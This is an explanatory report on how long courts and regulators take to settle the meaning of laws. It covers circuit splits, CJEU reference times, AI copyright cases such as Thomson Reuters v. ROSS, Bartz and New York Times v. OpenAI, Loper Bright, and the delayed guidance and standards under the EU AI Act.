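### Do courts learn from disagreement?

The usual defence of leaving a split open is that the law needs time to "percolate", so the Supreme Court can see how different courts' answers work before it chooses one. Shauku tested whether resolutions look like the result of this process.

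Under the theory, most resolutions should come a few years after a circuit split opens, once several courts have ruled but before waiting longer stops adding much. Only six of the 46 came between two and six years after the start, while 17 came earlier and 23 later. Shauku also checked which side won. The circuit that started the disagreement might have spotted a mistake, but its side won only 52% of the time. The side with more circuits won 48% of the time. Circuits with the most experience in a field had a clear advantage only in labour law. However, about two thirds of the resolutions came after three to seven circuits had ruled, which does fit the theory.

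Shauku concludes that there is little evidence of learning. The percentages are rough because there were only 46 resolutions, and they measure which side won, not the quality of the answer. The Court could learn much from reading both sides without favouring the majority or the dissenter. Still, people who defend long splits as a way to get better law need evidence that the law improves, and this study found little.

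In one of Shauku's cases, police had pointed a thermal imaging camera, then a new technology, at a house to detect heat from inside. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit reversed its own earlier ruling and joined four other circuits in holding that this was not a "search" under the Constitution, which ended the split among the appeals courts. A year later the Supreme Court took the case, Kyllo v. United States, and in 2001 it held that this was a search, contrary to all five courts.

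### How many splits open each year

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, lists rulings in which an appeals court acknowledges that it disagrees with another. *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026), published in February, lists 106 such rulings for 2025. An updated version from July, *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), lists 97.

The February and July figures both cover 2025, but they differ because the lists omit rulings that are no longer in force, and nine more rulings lost their force between the two dates. For example, the Supreme Court threw out the appeals court's ruling in an immigration case, and the full Sixth Circuit reversed a decision by three of its own judges in an insurance case. The February figure is closer to the number of disagreements that courts announced in 2025, while the July figure counts those that remained last summer. Both are undercounts, because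 the lists cover only topics of interest to Congress and only rulings in which the court acknowledges the conflict in its main opinion.

The Supreme Court decided 68 argued cases in its 2024 term. Even if it heard only splits, it could not resolve one year's list of them in a year. Congress can also end a split, but it seldom does. The July report cites a study that found only 65 instances between 1990 and 1998 in which Congress passed a law to overrule or confirm an appeals court's decision.

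Splits are nevertheless uncommon. The 12 regional appeals courts published 3,420 precedential opinions in the 2025 fiscal year, so the July list equals about 3% of a year's output. Most rulings apply law on which the appeals courts do not openly disagree.

A question can also reopen after decades of apparent agreement. The Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970 lets competing newspapers in financial trouble combine some operations without breaking antitrust law, if the Attorney General consents. The Justice Department said newspapers needed this consent only for the antitrust exemption, not for the arrangement to be lawful. Appeals courts accepted that view in 1976 and 1991. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected it and held that an arrangement between two newspaper owners was unenforceable without consent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2026.

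### How long a single case takes

The Court of Justice of the European Union took an average of 16.9 months to decide a preliminary reference in 2025, according to its *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. The average has stayed between 16.7 and 17.3 months since 2021. The SCHUFA reference took about 26 months, roughly nine months longer than average. But the court counts only from the date it receives a question, and OQ's complaint was almost three years old when the SCHUFA question arrived.

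The average also leaves out references that end without an answer. In 2025 that happened to 76 of the 458 references the court closed, counting joined cases as one, though some of the 76 went to a lower EU court that now handles certain subjects. The court's urgent procedure averaged 3.4 months but covers only fields such as asylum, criminal justice and child custody. The expedited procedure is open to any subject and averaged 7.4 months. The court rarely uses either. Gaudissart's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* counts 88 cases in 2025 with a request or proposal for faster treatment, and only seven in which the court began such treatment.

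According to the Administrative Office of the US Courts, the median federal civil case in recent years has ended in less than a year, usually by settlement or dismissal. Cases that reach trial have typically taken close to three years to get there, and appeals have taken roughly nine or ten months. A case that went to trial, was appealed, and then spent 18 months at the Supreme Court would take between five and six years. Slow proceedings therefore explain only a small part of the CFAA's 34 years.

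### Why the averages mislead

Van Buren is an easy example of slow law to find because a dispute that lasts for decades attracts more articles, conferences and draft bills than a question that one court answers quickly and without disagreement. Famous cases therefore exaggerate the usual delay. Samples of splits among appeals courts also exaggerate it, though less, because they leave out every question on which those courts agreed.

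Averages over finished disputes err in the other direction. They are too low because they leave out disputes that are still open. Suppose ten splits open in the same year. The Supreme Court resolves three of them after two years each, and the other seven are still open after 20 years. The average for the resolved splits is two years. Counting each open split at its current age raises the average for all ten to 14.6 years, and even that is too low because seven are still unresolved.

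Beim and Rader's three-year figure covers only resolved splits. The Supreme Court resolved fewer than half of the splits in their data, so the median split has no resolution date. Statisticians handle such data with survival analysis, which treats an open split as having lasted at least as long as its current age.

The problem is much smaller at the CJEU, because nearly every reference there eventually ends. The court had 772 references pending at the end of 2025 and had closed 561 during the year, this time counting joined cases separately. At that rate, the backlog would take about 16.5 months to clear, which is very close to the published average.

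With both errors in mind, the CFAA question looks unusual. Most legal questions never divide the appeals courts, and the Supreme Court never answers most of those that do. It answered the CFAA question about nine years after the circuits had clearly split, when an answer was unlikely. The data on circuit splits suggest that a disputed term in a new technology law will probably either reach the Supreme Court within a few years of the first disagreement or stay open for a very long time.

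### A fast case: ABC v. Aereo

The company Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet. It kept thousands of tiny antennas in a warehouse and assigned each viewer their own antenna and their own recording of the programme. American law gives copyright owners control over "public" performances. Aereo argued that each transmission was private because it went from one antenna to one person.

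The service launched in New York in March 2012, and the Supreme Court ruled against it two years and three months later, on 25 June 2014. The case moved this quickly for several reasons. The broadcasters saw the threat early because cable companies paid them large fees for the same programmes, and they sued two weeks before the launch. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the service while the case continued. Appeals courts must hear an appeal when a judge refuses such an order, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so the broadcasters did not have to wait for a final judgment. The trial judge refused the injunction in July 2012, and the Second Circuit upheld the refusal in April 2013. The two sides also largely agreed on how the system worked, so the courts mainly had to decide a question of law.

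The Supreme Court then took the case without waiting for a circuit split, although trial judges in California and Washington, D.C. had ruled against a similar service. Aereo had won in the Second Circuit, but it too urged the justices to hear the case, because it might otherwise have to fight the same suit in one city after another.

The ruling was fast only if counted from the launch or the lawsuit. The disputed definition comes from the Copyright Act of 1976, so it took almost 38 years to settle, longer than the CFAA took. Almost all of that time passed before Aereo existed. The Court reasoned that Aereo closely resembled the cable systems Congress had meant to cover in 1976, and it declined to say how the definition applies to cloud storage and other newer services. Aereo suspended its service three days after the ruling and filed for bankruptcy that November.

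Few disputes have a well-funded plaintiff, an early appeal and a winner who wants the Supreme Court to hear the case. In the computer crime dispute, even the government, which had lost in Nosal, did not ask the Court to review the decision.

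## Are court cases about AI moving faster?

In the older disputes, much of the delay came before anyone sued. Generative AI, which produces text or images, drew lawsuits almost immediately. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about a year artists, novelists and newspapers were suing AI developers. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies by May 2026.

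Once filed, AI lawsuits have moved at about the usual speed. Most often they concern whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted work without permission. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported in November that US courts had not settled this question. Only one federal appeals court has ruled on AI training and fair use, in a case about a search tool that a small company built before ChatGPT existed.

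### The four fair use factors

A developer has to copy works to train on them, and copying without permission infringes copyright unless a defence applies. American developers rely on the fair use defence. The Copyright Act of 1976 lists four factors for judges to weigh but does not say how much each one counts. The right-hand column below shows how a trial judge applied them in February 2025 to ROSS Intelligence, the maker of the search tool, according to Klehr's *Delaware Federal Court Rejects an AI Company's Fair Use Defense*.

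| Factor | What the judge considers | Favoured in ROSS |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Whether it is commercial, and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose | Copyright owner |
| Nature of the work | Whether the original is creative or mostly factual | ROSS |
| Amount used | How much of the original the copier took | ROSS |
| Market effect | Whether the use costs the owner sales or licence fees | Copyright owner |

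ROSS lost even though two of the four fair use factors favoured it, because the judge gave more weight to the other two, market effect first and then purpose. Both depend on evidence about what a product does and who stops buying the original because of it. A judge can rarely assess that evidence on a motion to dismiss, so a case usually has to go through discovery before the court can rule on fair use.

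### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court judgments. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. ROSS's tool returned relevant judgments when a user typed in a legal question. ROSS trained it on memos that another company's lawyers had written using those headnotes. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, and ROSS closed in January 2021, blaming the cost of the suit.

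The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left fair use to a jury in 2023, then changed his mind and ruled against ROSS in 2025. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026), he acknowledged the issues were "hard under existing precedent". He therefore let ROSS appeal before the rest of the case finished. The appeal still took until 29 September 2026, more than six years after the suit began.

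The Third Circuit upheld the ruling. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw.

Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Bibas had made the same distinction. According to Carlton Fields' *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, he noted that ROSS's tool gave users existing judgments and wrote nothing new. A developer that trains a general chatbot on millions of books can argue that its purpose differs much more from that of any one book than ROSS's did from Westlaw's.

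However, the distinction may not protect every generative model. A chatbot trained on headnotes to answer lawyers' questions would write new text but still compete with Westlaw. Under the court's reasoning, that competition might matter more than the fact that the text is new.

Klehr points to another part of Bibas's ruling that could help copyright owners against any developer. Bibas counted harm to a market for licensing works as training data. Developers reply that this reasoning is circular, because losing a licence fee is a legal harm only if the law already entitles the owner to charge one.

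The Third Circuit covers only Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while most of the large AI suits are in California and New York. The ruling may not be final even within the circuit, since ROSS has asked all its judges to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

### Two California rulings in one week

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other that training generative AI on books was fair use. They disagreed about market effect, the most important factor in fair use.

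In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Their later work may compete with the books they learned from, but copyright does not protect authors against such competition. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model can produce competing books in huge numbers and at almost no cost. He thought this could harm authors even if none of the new books copied theirs, an idea now called market dilution. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered hardly any evidence of such harm, but Chhabria warned that training without permission would often be illegal.

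Alsup's view fits the usual principle that copyright protects an author's expression, not the demand for a genre. A crime writer cannot sue a rival for publishing better crime novels. But the rival wrote those novels without copying the writer's books, whereas AI developers copied books to train their models, and the statute requires judges to consider how the copying affects the market. Chhabria's reading therefore has a basis in the text, though it goes further than most earlier cases, which counted sales lost to copies or close substitutes.

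EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that each decision was limited to the evidence in its own case. Even a broader ruling by a trial judge wouldn't bind other judges, including those in the same court. An appeal to the Ninth Circuit could have made one of the two views binding law in the western states, including California.

### How Bartz ended without an appeal

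The second half of Alsup's ruling went against Anthropic. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair use. He ordered a trial on the piracy and, in July 2025, let the authors sue on behalf of other copyright owners.

That exposed Anthropic to the risk of very large damages. The settlement covered about 480,000 books. Damages could range from $750 per work to a maximum of $150,000 for wilful infringement, so the total for those books could have been between about $360 million and $72 billion. In September 2025, three months before the planned trial, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book. According to Williams, the court gave final approval in July 2026.

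The settlement ended the case before the plaintiffs could challenge the finding that training was fair use or Anthropic could challenge the finding on piracy. Other developers can cite Alsup's opinion, but it does not bind other judges. Wilf-Townsend calls Bartz the only copyright ruling so far to bring major liability for an AI company, and notes that the liability was for piracy, not training.

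Kadrey did not produce a quick appeal either. The authors also accused Meta of distributing pirated books while it downloaded them, and that claim kept the case open after the fair use ruling.

### Where the time goes in New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Nearly three years later, the trial judge, Sidney Stein, has not decided whether the companies' AI training was fair use. The Times did not ask for an early order to stop the copying. A request for an early order had brought the Aereo case to an appeals court within 13 months of the suit.

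OpenAI asked the court in early 2024 to dismiss parts of the suit, but not the central claim about training. Judge Stein did not rule on that request until spring 2025, when he let most of the case continue. The court did not rule on the training claim in the first 15 months because neither side had asked it to.

Also in April 2025, a panel of judges combined a dozen similar cases and sent them to Stein (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Consolidation saves the parties from repeating discovery in every case and prevents contradictory rulings from different trial judges. But it also means the Times' suit moves at the pace of the group, which involves more lawyers, claims and documents.

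The longest fight was over users' conversations with ChatGPT. The news organisations wanted them as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduces articles, which bears on market effect. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, who handles disputes over evidence for Stein, ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally have deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy, and the order stopped applying to new chats that September. The two sides then argued over a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI wanted to hand over only those relevant to the plaintiffs' works, but in November the magistrate judge ordered it to produce the whole sample. Stein upheld that decision in January 2026, eight months after the original order.

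Wilf-Townsend follows the next stage of the case through the court's docket, its numbered list of filings and orders. In the first months of 2026 the docket grew from entry 1,082, a request for output logs from Microsoft's Copilot, to entry 1,266, a letter about confidentiality at an expert's deposition. By mid-May it had passed 1,300. A long docket doesn't prove that anyone wasted time, since the plaintiffs in Kadrey lost for lack of the kind of evidence these disputes are meant to produce. Better evidence may lead to a better ruling, but gathering it has taken most of the time since the case began.

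In September 2026 the parties finally asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. The US government supports OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that developers rely on fair use cases that the Supreme Court undermined in 2023. That year the Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of Prince to a magazine. The Court's reason was that the photograph Warhol based the portrait on could serve the same purpose.

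Even a clear ruling on training would leave part of the dispute open. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes a brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia. The foundation agrees that training was probably fair use, but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The news organisations claim infringement of 10.8 million works, so the loser has a strong reason to appeal. If Stein rules in early 2027 and the appeal takes the usual nine or ten months, the first appellate ruling would come around the end of that year, four years after the Times sued.

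### The cases beside the models

| Case | Step | Date | Time since suit | A leading model then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSS | Suit | May 2020 | – | GPT-3, announced that month |
| ROSS | Judge leaves fair use to a jury | September 2023 | 3 years 4 months | GPT-4 |
| ROSS | Same judge rejects fair use | February 2025 | 4 years 9 months | OpenAI o1 |
| ROSS | Third Circuit agrees | September 2026 | 6 years 4 months | GPT-6 Astra |
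| Kadrey | Suit | July 2023 | – | GPT-4 |
| Kadrey | Training found fair | June 2025 | 1 year 11 months | OpenAI o3 |
| New York Times | Suit | December 2023 | – | GPT-4 Turbo |
| New York Times | Consolidation | April 2025 | 1 year 3 months | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| New York Times | No fair use ruling yet | December 2026 | 2 years 11 months | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Bartz | Suit | August 2024 | – | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
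| Bartz | Training found fair | June 2025 | 10 months | OpenAI o3 |
| Bartz | Settlement announced | September 2025 | 1 year | GPT-5 |

The six years in ROSS are not unusual. Viacom's suit against YouTube took five years to reach an appeals ruling, and Stephanie Lenz's suit over her toddler's dancing video took eight. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the time horizons of leading models would have grown roughly 2,000-fold during the six years in ROSS. Bartz was exceptionally fast at ten months, but at the more recent doubling time of 4.3 months, time horizons would still grow fivefold in that period.

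This growth made no difference for ROSS, because the company had closed and its tool no longer changed. It matters more for claims of market dilution. The plaintiffs in Kadrey sued over Llama models that Meta had first released in early 2023, which were bad at writing novels. A judge who considers the dilution argument about a 2026 model might find much stronger evidence of competing books, and reach the opposite result without disagreeing with Chhabria about the law.

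### Copyright in what AI produces

Thaler v. Perlmutter was about whether anyone can own what a model makes. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with the US Copyright Office and named his AI system as its only author. The Office refused, and Thaler sued in June 2022. A trial judge upheld the refusal in August 2023, and in March 2025 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

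That took less than four years from suit to final refusal, through all three levels of court. Thaler had told the Office that no human contributed to the picture, so the facts were undisputed and the courts could go straight to the legal question. But this also limits what the case settled. Most people who make pictures with AI choose the prompts, reject many results and edit the ones they like, and the appeals court did not decide how much of that work makes a person the author. Jason Allen raised that question directly in a suit he filed in Colorado in September 2024. He says he wrote more than 600 prompts for one image.

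Wilf-Townsend warns against reading the Supreme Court's refusal as sympathy for human artists. He expects the justices to avoid AI copyright cases for as long as they can, unless appeals courts split on an important question or a ruling threatens the industry's finances.

### Like Company v. Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the CJEU came from Hungary. Like Company, which runs several news websites, sued Google over the chatbot now called Gemini. It alleges that Google trained the underlying models on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court put four questions to the CJEU, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

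The case was referred on 3 April 2025 and heard on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. By the hearing, Like Company was also complaining about AI Mode, a search feature Google launched only in 2025. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered an opinion on 3 November, two months after the date announced by Google's lawyers at Hengeler Mueller.

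In that opinion, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) advises the judges not to answer the questions about training. He found nothing to show that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. Also, the right Like Company relies on covers only "online use" of press articles, and in his view training is not an online use. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had urged caution too in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026).

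Szpunar discusses training anyway, while calling some of his views provisional. A 2019 EU directive lets people copy works for "text and data mining" if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved that right. The directive defines such mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. Szpunar thinks this definition generally covers training a language model.

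The Advocate General recommends that the judges focus on what happens when the chatbot fetches an article to answer a question. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion, gives two considerations for deciding whether this infringes the publisher's right to control copying. One is whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall. The other is whether its answer repeats only the facts, which nobody owns, or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. If the judges adopt this test, national courts will still have to decide how similar an answer can be to the article before it infringes.

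The reference has been pending for 20 months, longer than the CJEU's average of about 17. Mondaq's *First Ever CJEU Case on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025) predicted a ruling in 2027, which still looks likely because the judges have only begun to deliberate. If they follow Szpunar's advice on the training questions, Europe will get no binding answer to those questions until another national court sends the CJEU a case with better evidence.

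## Can official guidance settle meaning sooner?

A court has to wait for a dispute, but the authority in charge of a law can publish its interpretation at any time, even before the law applies. The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, relies heavily on such guidance. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission issued its first guidelines on it about six months later. By comparison, the CJEU usually takes about 17 months to answer a question after receiving it. However, guidance normally does not bind courts, and the kind with the most legal force under the AI Act has taken the longest to arrive.

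### What each kind of guidance can do

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act classes recruitment as a "high-risk" use of AI, which brings duties such as managing risks and keeping records. The company wants to know whether the Act covers its product and, if so, what it has to do.

Guidelines help mainly with the first question. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that do and do not count as high-risk. The Commission says they are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects the national authorities that enforce these rules to follow the guidelines. Publishing guidelines also limits what an authority can do. In a 2005 case about competition fines, the CJEU held that the Commission cannot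 depart from its own guidelines without giving reasons that are compatible with equal treatment. A company that follows an authority's guidelines is therefore fairly safe from action by that authority, but a court could still read the law differently and rule against the company.

A code of practice is more like a set of instructions. Independent experts drafted the AI Act's code for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, after consulting developers, researchers and campaign groups. A developer that signs the code can rely on it to show compliance with the Act. But according to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that the developer complies.

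Harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, do create that presumption. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system built to it meets the duties the standard covers. The recruitment company does not have to use the standard, but doing so gives it something close to a safe harbour, because an authority that objects to the software has to show why the presumption is wrong. The CJEU ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that it can interpret them, so a standard can itself be the subject of a preliminary reference.

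American agencies similarly distinguish binding rules from guidance. To make a binding rule, an agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them. It can skip these steps for an interpretive statement, which explains how it reads a law, or a policy statement, which explains how it plans to use its powers. Neither has the force of law. For example, the Justice Department's 2022 policy on charges under the computer crime law guides its prosecutors but not judges.

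### What Loper Bright changed

For 40 years, American courts helped agencies settle the meaning of unclear laws. Under a 1984 Supreme Court ruling, Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read it differently.

The Supreme Court ended this practice on 28 June 2024 in Loper Bright v. Raimondo. Herring fishers had challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats, although the statute did not say who should pay. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a six-justice majority that judges must find the best reading of a statute for themselves. An agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it. Congress can still authorise an agency to define a term, within limits that courts will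 enforce.

Loper Bright affects guidance mostly indirectly, because most informal guidance never qualified for Chevron deference. The Supreme Court had held in 2000 and 2001 that opinion letters and similar documents deserve weight only to the extent that their reasoning is persuasive. But if guidance met resistance, the agency could put the same reading into a formal rule, and courts nationwide then had to accept that reading if it was reasonable. The law professor Peter Strauss argued in 1987 that this deference made up for the Supreme Court's small caseload, because it gave appeals courts less room to disagree with one another. Since Loper Bright, an agency can still write the rule, but each appeals court decides for itself whether the rule matches the best reading of the statute. Circuit splits over agencies' readings should therefore become more common.

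A dispute over junk faxes shows that an agency's interpretation may now settle little. A 1991 law restricts unsolicited advertisements sent to a "telephone facsimile machine". In 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that the term did not cover online services that deliver faxes much like email. A trial court treated the decision as binding and greatly narrowed a class action against the healthcare company McKesson. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial judges must interpret the law themselves in such cases, with appropriate respect for the agency's view. The parties then had to argue the question again, more than five years after the FCC's decision.

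But deference did not always settle meaning either. Between 2015 and 2024, the FCC changed its mind three times about whether broadband was a "telecommunications service" or an "information service" under a 1996 law. The classification determined whether the agency could impose strict rules on internet providers. Appeals courts upheld opposite answers in 2016 and 2019 because both were reasonable readings of the law. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, relying on Loper Bright, held that broadband is an information service. Another circuit could disagree, but new FCC commissioners cannot simply reverse the ruling. Without deference, a law's meaning may take longer to settle, but the answer should last longer.

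### How quickly the AI Act's guidance arrived

| Guidance | Due | Published | Original start of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on banned practices | No date in the Act | 4 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Guidelines on high-risk classification | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
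| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | First one took legal effect on 14 October 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The Act's first bans cover practices such as social scoring and building facial recognition databases by scraping the internet. The Commission published guidelines on the bans two days after they took effect, but authorities could not impose fines for another six months. The code came out about ten weeks late, 23 days before developers' duties began, but the Commission could not fine developers until August 2026. In both cases, the delay did much less harm because penalties started later than the rules.

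Duties and penalties for most high-risk systems were due to start together in August 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The European Commission was due to publish guidelines on what counts as high-risk six months before the August 2026 date. It released a draft 106 days late and took comments until 23 June (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Even if the Commission had finished the text the day after comments closed, companies would have had less than six weeks to act on it before the August start date.

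The standards took even longer. The Commission requested them in May 2023, before the Act became law, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). CEN and CENELEC work through committees of national experts who seek consensus, which is slow when the subject is new. They adopted their first standard on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. By then, 41 months had passed since the request.

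That first standard covers only the quality management system, the procedures a company uses to organise and check its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader set, most of which is still in development. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and was referring developers to the code instead.

### How late guidance moved the deadlines

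Duball reports that more than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules, largely because guidance and standards were missing. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, would postpone those rules. In January 2026 Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told a parliamentary committee that the proposal would allow "a bit more time" to finish the guidelines and standards.

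The Commission wanted the start date to depend on that work, with high-risk duties applying six or 12 months after it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available. Two final dates would have limited the delay. Parliament and the Council instead agreed on a fixed timetable, according to the Council's press release in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It delayed duties for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI built into regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028.

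The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, 12 days before the Commission released its draft guidelines. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

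The lawmakers' stated reason was that without standards, guidance and national authorities, compliance would be much more expensive and countries would apply the rules differently. This argument is strong for small companies, which cannot easily work out on their own what terms like "appropriate" accuracy require. But standards are voluntary, and the duties were already in the Act. A large company could have documented its own method of meeting them and defended it if an authority objected.

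Postponing a law because its guidance is late also gives some of the people writing the standards less reason to hurry, because they work for companies that must comply and delay postpones those companies' duties. Fixed dates reduce this problem but do not remove it, since lawmakers who have moved a deadline once can move it again. Meanwhile, job applicants must wait 16 more months for protection. At METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, the time horizons of leading AI models would grow about 13-fold in that period.

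Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and some companies will have to assess how it may affect people's fundamental rights, using an official template. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the template is still a draft, open for comment until 15 January 2027. Under the original timetable, the duty to carry out these assessments would have begun in August 2026.

The lawmakers also used the Omnibus to settle some of the Act's meaning directly. AI that serves as a "safety component" of a regulated product can count as high-risk, and they found the Act's definition of that term too unclear. The new text excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally be excluded, but not if a fault could injure passengers. This amendment binds courts,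 unlike guidelines, and took about eight months from proposal to law. But the same regulation also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider can break this ban by failing to take "reasonable and adequate" safety measures, a new standard that will need interpretation.

### Why agencies turn to guidance

*Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), by the law professor Thomas McGarity, is a classic account of why American agencies rely on informal guidance. Congress and presidents had required agencies to analyse the costs and other effects of proposed rules in ever more detail, and courts struck down rules if an agency had not responded thoroughly to objections. Agencies therefore had to spend years preparing each rule for a lawsuit. McGarity called this ossification and argued that it pushed agencies towards policy statements,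 manuals and other informal documents, which they could issue without the same procedures. It also discouraged them from updating old rules, because each revision had to go through those procedures again.

The evidence for this shift is mixed. Connor Raso's *Strategic or Sincere?* (2010) examined the guidance that American agencies classed as significant and found little sign that they commonly used it to avoid making rules. But Raso relied partly on the agencies' own lists, and an agency that wanted to avoid scrutiny had a reason to leave documents off them. *Loper Bright* probably strengthens the incentive McGarity described, because completing the long rulemaking process no longer earns an agency deference for its reading of the statute.

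EU lawmakers have also opted for a document with less legal force, though their aim was to give companies more flexibility rather than to escape a burdensome procedure. The AI Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for how companies monitor high-risk systems after selling them. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

### Is quick guidance worth its weaknesses?

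Guidance can go into detail that neither a statute nor a judgment would provide. For example, an employer could use a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use its provider intends, as shown in instructions, advertising and other documents. The Commission's draft guidelines treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A court might need several cases to address the same points.

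Even guidance this detailed can leave the law uncertain. The Commission's reading closes an easy way around the law, but a provider could argue that failing to exclude a use is different from intending it. If the CJEU agreed, companies would have spent money complying with duties they never had.

Even detailed guidance can need further interpretation. In October 2026, 15 months after the code of practice appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* examined how developers should interpret just one of the code's commitments. That commitment concerns who within a company is responsible for managing serious risks. The study uses the methods courts apply to statutes, such as considering the ordinary meaning of the words and the purpose behind them.

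An authority can revise guidance quickly when technology changes, but it can also do so when only the politics have changed. In May 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published guidance on how a 1964 civil rights law applies to software used to select workers. It removed the document from its website in January 2025, after a new president took office. The law had not changed, but employers had lost the official explanation of how it applied to this software.

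Critics also object that officials can use guidance to make law without being accountable for it. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), based on 135 interviews, found that American companies often feel they have to follow guidance, especially if they need an agency's approval or deal with its inspectors regularly. The lack of binding force then hurts these companies, because it makes guidance harder to challenge. The CJEU held in 2021 that a French banking federation could not have asked the EU courts directly to annul a regulator's guidelines, because the guidelines were not binding. A national court can still ask the CJEU whether such guidelines are valid, but only once there is a dispute, which brings back much of the delay that guidance was meant to avoid.

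Public consultation answers part of this objection, and the Commission consulted on its high-risk guidelines. The objection is stronger for standards, which private bodies write and usually sell. In 2024 the CJEU ruled that people must be able to read harmonised standards for free on request, because they are part of EU law. The ruling makes the standards easier to access but doesn't give the public a greater role in writing them.

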